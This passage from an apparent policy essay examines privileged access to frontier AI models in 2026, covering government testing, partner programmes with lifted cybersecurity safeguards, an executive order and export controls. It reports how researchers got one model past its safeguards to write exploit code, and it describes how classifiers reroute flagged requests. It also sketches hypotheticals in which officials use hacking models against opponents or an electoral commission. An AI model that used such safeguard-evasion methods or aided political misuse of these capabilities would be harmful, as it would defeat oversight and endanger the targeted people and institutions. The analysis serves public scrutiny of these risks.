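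Government testers get deeper access than outside evaluators. AISI has received models without safeguards and, according to its blog, has also tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models. Few people can therefore check a government's conclusions. If CAISI decided that a model was too dangerous for anyone but the government, a university laboratory with only the public version could not repeat the test behind that decision.

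### When testers answer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about a request that CAISSI's staff report informally to a White House office.

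Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre was never very independent. It already answered to Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, who according to Reuters had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it six months earlier. One director, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The lack of published evaluations since June probably matters more than the new reporting line, because outside experts can check an evaluation for mistakes only if it is published, whoever the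 testers report to.

Reporting a test's results to the White House does not by itself turn the test into operational use. An official who reads that a model broke into a simulated network has learned about the model's abilities but has not used them against a real network. Testing can more easily become operational use if the official also chooses what to test.

Suppose the official proposes a more realistic exercise, in which testers point a reduced-safeguard model at an exact copy of the opposition party's messaging app, and they report that the model found a way to read the messages. As an evaluation, this is better evidence than an attack on an invented network. But the official now knows that he can read his opponents' messages, and if the testers kept the exploit, he no longer needs the model to do it. Whether this was a test depends on whether the testers then told the app's maker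 about the flaw and destroyed the exploit, or handed the exploit over. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported anything of this kind at CAISSI.

The risk would grow if the testing moved to an agency that has its own use for exploits. Gold reports that some officials want to route it through the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign systems as part of its work. Others object that CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the testing. The secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what happened to the exploits.

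### What an officeholder could gain

Test results are useful even to someone who has no access to the model. They show that the model exists, what it can do and which tricks get past its safeguards. If the developer has not blocked those tricks by the release date, a person who knows them can get answers from the public version that other customers cannot. An official could also offer a company a mild report in return for a favour. Five developers have agreements with CAISI, so someone who sees all its results may know more about the frontier as a whole than the chief executive of any one company.

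An ordinary government tester could do little with this access. She may have a model without safeguards while the public has nothing as good, and its hacking ability could help in a struggle for power. Her lead lasts only a week or two, though, which is enough time to steal files but not to carry out most political plans. Her colleagues may notice what she does, and so may the developer if the model runs on its servers. Like the engineer at Anthropic, she has no position of authority. Most of this also applies to employees of METR or Apollo, who often have a weaker version of the model and less time.

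A senior White House official holds the position. The checks on him are also weak because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on models and has no permanent director. If his office also decided which other governments could test a model first, as the National Cyber Director's office tried to do in September, he could delay a second assessment of it.

His lead is the doubtful part, because he knows about the model but can't use it himself. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model, which is plenty for the three-day crisis described earlier, and he could have longer if the model is never released to the public. But CAISI's tests concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, so he would learn little from them about whether the model could help him win over generals or judges. To find out, he would have to get someone to run it for him,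 and any of the centre's roughly 30 employees could refuse or tell a reporter. A government contract with the developer would let him give his own staff access to the model without calling it a test.

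## Partners given models early or with fewer safeguards

Government testers get a model to find out what it can do, while vetted partners get it for real work, usually finding and fixing flaws in software. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had programmes for these partners.

Early access and lifted safeguards are separate privileges. Early access gives partners an advantage in everything the model can do, but only until general release. Lifted safeguards help only with the subjects the developer names, but the benefit lasts until the developer changes its rules. The cybersecurity defenders who had Gemini 4 Carbon 13 days before the public had a head start on every kind of task. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 for partners and Claude Fable 5.2 for the public on the same day, 9 November 2026, so partners got no head start, only a version that helps with more security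 or biology work. Some partners got Mythos later than the public got Fable. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for government security teams on Amazon's GovCloud service on 30 November.

The first partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, got the model nine weeks before the public got one of its class from the company, and without the blocks on hacking that Anthropic later put on the public version. Early access and fewer safeguards affect power differently. A party leader who wants better political advice than her opponents would benefit from early access to a stronger model, but lifting its safeguards on hacking would not improve the advice.

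### One model in two versions

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners. The two models differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a request is flagged, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

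Anthropic made the classifiers cautious enough to catch some harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, the company considers Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's. By that account, partners gained nothing from using Mythos 5 for tasks such as summarising a contract or writing a speech.

Later versions of Mythos and Fable mostly have similar scores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. The difference can be larger in programming, where ordinary work sometimes looks like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version of Mythos scored 60.9% on one coding test, while the September version of Fable scored 55.8%.

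The classifiers can also restrict a few people heavily while triggering in an average of 5% of sessions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are security specialists, everyone has the same number of sessions, and the classifiers trigger in every specialist's session and nobody else's. The average is 5%, but the specialists are sent to the older model in every session, while the other 950 users don't notice any restriction.

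A partner's version is much better for those specialists. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Ordinary customers would probably get less than 40%, because Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when the company set it to refuse flagged requests instead of passing them on. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

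Since June, Anthropic has blocked fewer kinds of request, but partners have gained more on those it still blocks. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which cut interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in its coding tool. The safeguards still redirected requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) or search compiled programs for flaws.

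The partners' model kept improving. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% two months later. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An ordinary customer who asks for an exploit in December 2026 therefore gets the same older model as in June, while partners have gone from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

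### Separate access for biology

Anthropic lifts safeguards by subject. It keeps the limits on biology for cybersecurity partners, while selected biologists can get a version that helps with biology and chemistry but still blocks hacking. They apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program's first participants had joined by September 2026.

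The same skill can make this access both valuable and dangerous. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions can help with gene therapy, but also with designing a dangerous virus. The benefits to medicine could be large. Outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

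A model's help with biology is less useful than its help with hacking to someone who wants political power. An infectious weapon is hard to aim, and using one would not make officials or soldiers obey. Someone could still threaten to use one, which is one reason to restrict biology access.

### Three companies' programmes

Project Glasswing began with large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with security firms such as CrowdStrike. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack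 could affect more than 100 million people.

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top level of its Cyber Verification Program, which outside security professionals can apply to join. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, and Google's is the Fairwind Program, which it launched in September 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program, including former Glasswing members | Daybreak | Fairwind |
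| Members | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June | Include Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks | More than 650 partners worldwide |
| Who can join | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest level | Individuals, businesses and governments at the Blue level | Selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners |
| What they get | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity safeguards | A general model with adjusted safeguards (Blue) or specialised hacking models (Red) | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool for fixing code |
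| Entry checks | Identity checks; higher levels also require staff background checks and evidence about the team's work | Approval, with identity verification | Background checks on the organisation |
| Limits on use | Authorised work, with records kept by default | Authorised defensive work, under OpenAI's usage policies | Defensive and research work by security teams, whose use the partner must track |

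Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out rules for three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with permission, and allows up to 75 approved users per organisation. Specialized Access allows up to 25 and covers tests of systems such as power grids, interbank transfers and aircraft software. Anthropic reviews each application for this level with the US government. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage at every level.

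OpenAI gives some partners a more specialised model as well as fewer refusals. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes a Blue level with an adjusted version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a Red level that includes the more specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by optimising Sol for advanced hacking tasks, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse some especially risky requests, such as finding weak points in live systems. By November there was also a GPT-6 Cyber.

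Google likewise reserves a specialised model for its Fairwind partners, who can use it with the repair tool CodeMender. But according to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models.

All three programmes rely partly on members to supervise themselves. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires partners to track their employees' use and forbids them to resell access. Some customers are exempt from Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and can use Mythos for internal security work without leaving records with Anthropic. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring will continue, but the customer will by default do any human review. If the suspicious requests came from the customer's chief executive, that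 review could be about as weak as a developer's review of its own leadership.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic and Google make similar arguments for giving selected defenders strong hacking models first. Such a model can find flaws that people and older tools missed, and attackers will soon have one too. Defenders who get it first can fix their software before attackers are ready. A small group is enough to start with, because millions of people depend on the same software.

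There is good evidence that the models can find such flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The makers of both programs have fixed these flaws.

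Attackers got similar abilities sooner than Anthropic seems to have planned for. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. But GPT-5.5 had already come out in April, and by about September the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. If GLM-5.3 is good enough for an attacker, defenders had about five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. A harder attack might still need a better model, which would give defenders longer.

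The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that defenders will use the time to repair their software. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic said that month that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by then, but that helps with only one of these steps. In October, when it announced a wider security programme, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

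A head start can still be worthwhile if partners fix the most dangerous flaws first. One repair to the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, protects everyone who installs it. But publishing a repair also shows attackers what was wrong, so people who update slowly may briefly be in more danger than before.

This argument justifies only early access. Keeping safeguards in place for the public after the head start ends needs a different reason, which is that a company can't reliably tell a defender's request for an exploit from an attacker's. That reason weakens as attackers get open-weight models that write exploits, because criminals can use those models while the restrictions still burden honest defenders outside the programme. Anthropic can reply that its own model is better and would make criminals more dangerous. But the case for admitting more defenders quickly gets stronger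 as open-weight models get closer to Anthropic's in capability.

### Who gets in and who stays out

Large firms dominated the first group of partners, and some belong to several programmes. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners, and The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for Cybersecurity Research and Threat Detection* reports that they also take part in OpenAI's programme. Beginning with companies whose software nearly everyone uses makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

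However, the number of people affected is a poor guide to political importance. Someone who wanted to weaken an opposition party might attack its membership database, a local newspaper's server or a court's filing system. Any of these attacks would probably affect far fewer than 100 million people, but it could matter more in a constitutional crisis than a flaw in a popular video player. Security staff at parties, newspapers and courts could apply for Defense Access from October, six months after the first partners got Mythos Preview.

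It was also hard for outsiders to tell how Anthropic chose its partners. In June, the company did not name the 150 new organisations or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* pointed out. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). One good reason to keep the list private is that publishing it would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company chose members for their importance or for the business they bring.

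Anthropic's October rules improved matters by listing the evidence each kind of applicant needs. A small testing firm, for instance, must show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic still makes the final decision and can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. OpenAI also decides who gets its specialised models, although it has said it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop. It tells security companies interested in its partner programme that applying guarantees neither a place nor access to a model.

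These decisions can affect competition between security firms. A firm without access may lose customers to an equally skilled competitor that can test software faster. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Admission can also be good publicity. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) is an article about Anthropic accepting the security company in August. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it admits, since it sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs.

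Anthropic's code-scanning product reduces the disadvantage of being outside the programme. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos without direct access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested repair, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

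Supplying only a model's results is safer than supplying the model, but the results can still help an attacker. Suppose a company scans a program that includes an open-source library, and the scan finds a serious flaw in the library. The company now knows how to protect itself, but it also has a clue about how to attack everyone else who uses the library. It would still have to write the exploit with another model or its own staff, whereas a partner with Red Team Access could ask Mythos to write it.

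### A bank, a cloud provider and a security firm

The same model can have very different effects depending on who holds it, as three hypothetical partners illustrate. The first is a large bank with Specialized Access. It has better help with hacking than most other banks, and this advantage could last for months because the block on Fable has no end date. Suppose its testers find a flaw in payment software that 40 other banks use. They could fix their own copy, tell nobody and threaten to stop their competitors' payments. That would be extortion, which breaks the programme's rules, and any of the testers could report it. But if the bank is exempt from data retention, Anthropic might have no record of what the model wrote.

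The bank meets the conditions of lead, relevance and duration. It is doubtful that the bank is free from checks, and its position is weak for taking control of a government. It has money and lobbyists, but a flaw in payment software would not give it soldiers or public office. It could, however, cause a financial crisis that someone else might exploit.

A cloud provider is in a stronger position. Ministries, political parties and newspapers may all keep their data on its machines, and it has the computing power to run thousands of copies of a model. But it already controls those machines, so a better hacking model adds less than one might expect. The model would mainly reduce the number of people needed to abuse this control. Executives who wanted to get around a customer's encryption today might need a team of engineers, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist, but with a capable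 model two or three people might be enough.

The provider's lead is also doubtful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined Glasswing at its launch, so each had two direct competitors with the same model and a commercial interest in exposing its misconduct. If one of them did gain political influence, it would probably be because a government could not function without its servers. Privileged access to Mythos would not create that dependence, though it would help the company hide an abuse.

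The security firm has little political power, but it may have clients who do. It breaks into systems with permission, and it may already have passwords to some of its clients' networks. It needs separate approval from Anthropic to use Mythos for clients. This approval is usually for a service in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished work. Suppose an interior minister hires the firm to test the electoral commission's computers two months before an election. The minister says his department is responsible for their security, so the firm records the test as authorised. He then learns from the firm's report how to read the commission's messages and delay the publication of results.

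All five conditions could hold for the minister. The commission lacks an equally good model, the hacking ability is relevant, and the lead only has to last until the election. His office would let him exploit a disrupted result. The checks could fail because the firm's requests look like an ordinary penetration test. Anthropic bans election interference, but its reviewers would have to recognise it from technical records, and the firm's staff might not know what the minister intended. Requiring the commission's permission would be a stronger check than accepting the word of whoever pays for the test.

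## Governments that decide who gets access

Until June 2026, American developers alone chose which banks, cloud providers and security firms got their strongest models early. Since then, officials in Washington have had a say. Gatekeeping is the power to decide who else may use a model. Using a model takes an account, computing power and someone who knows what to ask, but a gatekeeper may never have used it and only needs to be able to approve names or remove them from a list.

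The same person can have the power both to use a model and to decide who else gets access, as a developer's chief executive does. A government tester can use a model but has no say over anyone else's access, while an official who clears a company's first customers may control access without being able to use the model. Safeguards and logs apply only to use, so a classifier that blocks requests for help with a coup does not stop an official from turning down a newspaper's application for access.

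### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a process for models with strong hacking skills. Officials test these skills with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others, sets the level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

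Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. If the government took its full 30 days and the partner stage lasted 13, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days.

The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that was superb at political strategy but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. But early access covers everything a model can do, so a list drawn up for cyber defence also gives its members a head start in business and politics.

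The order requires rules on confidentiality, insider threats and the government's use of the models, but leaves the content of those rules to a later framework. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. If agencies do this, access could spread more widely than it did under the companies, which started with some of the world's largest firms.

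One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits the clause to David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology and feared that licensing would serve the biggest developers. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and doesn't promise that the government will never block a model. Another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

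### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, and faced financial penalties if it did not comply.

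The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The research company Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

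The official's reasons were that another company said it had found a way round the safeguards and that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

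Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But its comparison rightly tests whether the trick gave an attacker anything new, and others can repeat that comparison. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his industry thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Amazon report therefore looks like a poor reason to withdraw the model. Officials may have had a better one, but their letter to Anthropic gave no details.

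Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). Officials may have cared more about who was using a model than about what it would refuse, since Mythos 5 went to a small set of American organisations and Fable 5 had gone to the general public.

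Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for foreigners inside and outside the country. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for official research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only better security, but the word could cover much more.

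### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

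On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name publicly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customer names and got feedback on them. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July.

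The June order provides for choosing partners jointly, although the government did not yet have a framework for doing so. Quartz (2026) argues instead that the order set up only a voluntary review and that the approved list went beyond it. OpenAI called its own cooperation voluntary, and it had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Still, any developer could see that a competitor had declined a request to pause and lost its two best models three days after releasing them, so officials hardly needed to threaten anyone.

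### Gold Eagle and the secret framework

The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which the White House launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. On 17 July CNBC reported, in a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would have central authority over choosing partners. That would greatly expand its job, since the order gives it no role in deciding access.

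The White House denied that it approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," an official said, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, contrasts this with what CNBC's sources said, which was that the government had to approve both Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists.

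The evidence from June favours the sources' account. OpenAI publicly said that its first customers needed government clearance, and the Commerce Department told Anthropic in writing which kind of customer could have Mythos 5. For later releases, that account rests on the word of two anonymous people. Both accounts could be accurate in a sense, if companies make the final decision but almost always follow the government's advice.

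The administration completed its framework on 1 August and decided not to publish it. Three days later it went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Defenders of the secrecy pointed to national security and said the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, says in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the government may have good reasons to classify the test itself, but none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is a good one, because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, while an attacker would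 learn very little from a list of the conditions that a hospital must meet to become a partner.

The secrecy also put some developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August discussions. A small developer may not learn that its model is covered until it asks, while a large company that has read the rules can plan a release date around them. News broke on 8 September that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

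Companies seeking access had even less information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested in September that membership of the "trusted partner" programme might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Without published criteria, a company that failed to get in could not know whether officials distrusted it, had never heard of it or had no places left.

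### The releases of autumn 2026

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon, the best-documented restricted release of the autumn, looked more like the old arrangement. Google gave the model first to members of its Fairwind Program, who have to meet criteria set by Google DeepMind. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's safeguards before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. The partner stage lasted exactly as long as GPT-5.6's.

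| Model | Restriction | Length | Who chose the users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offline for everyone from 12 June; controls lifted 30 June | 18 days | Nobody had access | Export controls |
| Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June; back for some US organisations on 26 June | 14 days offline | Anthropic, with government approval | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, with government approval | Government request |
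| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders from 28 October to 10 November | 13 days | Google, by its own account | Company decision |
| Fable 5.2 | None announced; public release on 9 November | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Officials may have stepped back after the summer, but the framework also moves their involvement to before a model is announced, when outsiders cannot see it. If the government has had a model for 30 days and reviewed the list of partners before the announcement, it has no need to step in afterwards, and the release looks like the company's own decision. The September request to keep new models from Britain's testers shows that officials were still trying to control the order of access. Public evidence does not settle whether anyone in Washington saw Google's list of first users for Carbon.

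### The security case and its critics

Officials have a serious argument for some control. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a hostile intelligence service got it before hospitals and power companies had repaired their systems, the damage could last much longer than a two-week delay. The government also knows things a developer does not, such as which networks are already under attack and which firms foreign spies have infiltrated. And voters can remove a government, at least in principle, but not the people at Anthropic who chose the first Glasswing partners.

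Anthropic accepts much of this. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It also argues that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly every new frontier model, because all known safeguards have some narrow weakness. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Both companies lose money when a release is delayed, but OpenAI's point about defenders is still valid, because a security team that officials leave off the list has to wait even if its software badly needs repair.

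Trump's allies disagreed about the policy. Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic's April warning about Mythos had some truth to it, but he blamed the company for frightening Washington. After the restrictions on GPT-5.6, he warned that the government was abandoning the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

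Other critics worry more about officials' discretion than about delay. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly thinks the United States has had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Insurance Journal (2026) made the same charge in June, noting that the administration had done what its own order disclaimed.

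Such a system tends to favour companies that already have people in Washington. OpenAI could send engineers to answer questions, and Anthropic could offer staff and computing power for government research. A start-up with 30 employees could do neither. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework does not restrict open models once they are released. This helps some smaller developers, but not those that want to keep their weights private. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, takes the exemption as a sign that the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

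The charge of political favouritism is harder to assess. Critics raised it even before the order, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist when Lutnick's letter arrived, and RUSI sees the company as the public example of what the government can do to a developer. OpenAI received a polite request, while Anthropic received an order enforced by penalties. A plainer explanation for the difference is that Anthropic had refused to pause and its models were already in use, while OpenAI cooperated before its launch. The evidence that officials used access to punish or reward anyone is circumstantial, but because the list and the criteria are both secret, the evidence would probably look much the same if they had.

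### Foreign governments and users

A government has good reason to treat some foreigners differently, because intelligence services can pose as ordinary companies and a country still repairing its networks needs to keep a strong hacking model away from them. But nationality is a crude test, since Lutnick's directive shut out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices and would have let in an American who secretly worked for a foreign state. To enforce a rule like this without cutting everybody off, developers would have to check every user's citizenship, which would also create a record of who uses which model.

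Allies could not count on access either. In early July, after the controls had ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking them from the most powerful models and described such models as new instruments of American influence. Anthropic was then negotiating with the government over restoring its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The delay also carried a risk for Americans, because companies in many countries run the same software.

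Chinese models give foreign users an alternative, though not an equal one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios, expects them, especially the open-weight ones, to be an attractive back-up for some uses. During the 18-day suspension, a German company could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it had little immediate need for a Chinese model. A downloaded model is valuable because no government can switch it off. Leicht doubts that this will restrain Washington, because no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or has the chips to fill them.

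On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, an app or an API. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

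The American directive controlled the use of two models, wherever their servers were. China's draft would control the transfer of the technology out of the country. Under the draft, a hospital in Kenya could keep using a restricted Chinese model on servers in China, but the developer would need permission to install it in Nairobi. The hospital would not control the model, and China could still cut off its access later under some other rule.

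Government rules on who gets access to a model can give one country power over another without giving anyone more power at home. They can also affect politics abroad. Suppose a prime minister in an allied country faces a close election. An American official approves her party's software supplier for access to a new model but rejects the opposition's supplier. The opposition cannot vote against the official, and its country's courts have no authority over him. He could present the decision as an ordinary security matter, and the prime minister would owe him a favour.

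### An official who never uses the model

A gatekeeper can trade access for support in a similar way at home. Imagine a White House official who approves 20 of 60 applications for early access to a model. One of the other 40 comes from a telecoms group that owns the country's most popular news channel. Two of the group's competitors have been approved. The official tells the group he has concerns he cannot discuss. A week later, the channel drops an investigation into the president's family, and the group's application is approved.

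The official who controls access has no lead of his own, but he has given the group's competitors one and can end it whenever he likes. The relevance condition is easier for him to meet than for someone who uses the model, because the model does not have to be good at winning over generals or judges. Companies only have to want it badly enough to do something in return.

Duration is his main weakness. The group could simply wait, since the partner stages for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon lasted only 13 days. But the official can do the same with the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a frontier model about every 51 days since 2025. If each release began with a 13-day partner stage, a company that never made the list would be behind its competitors for

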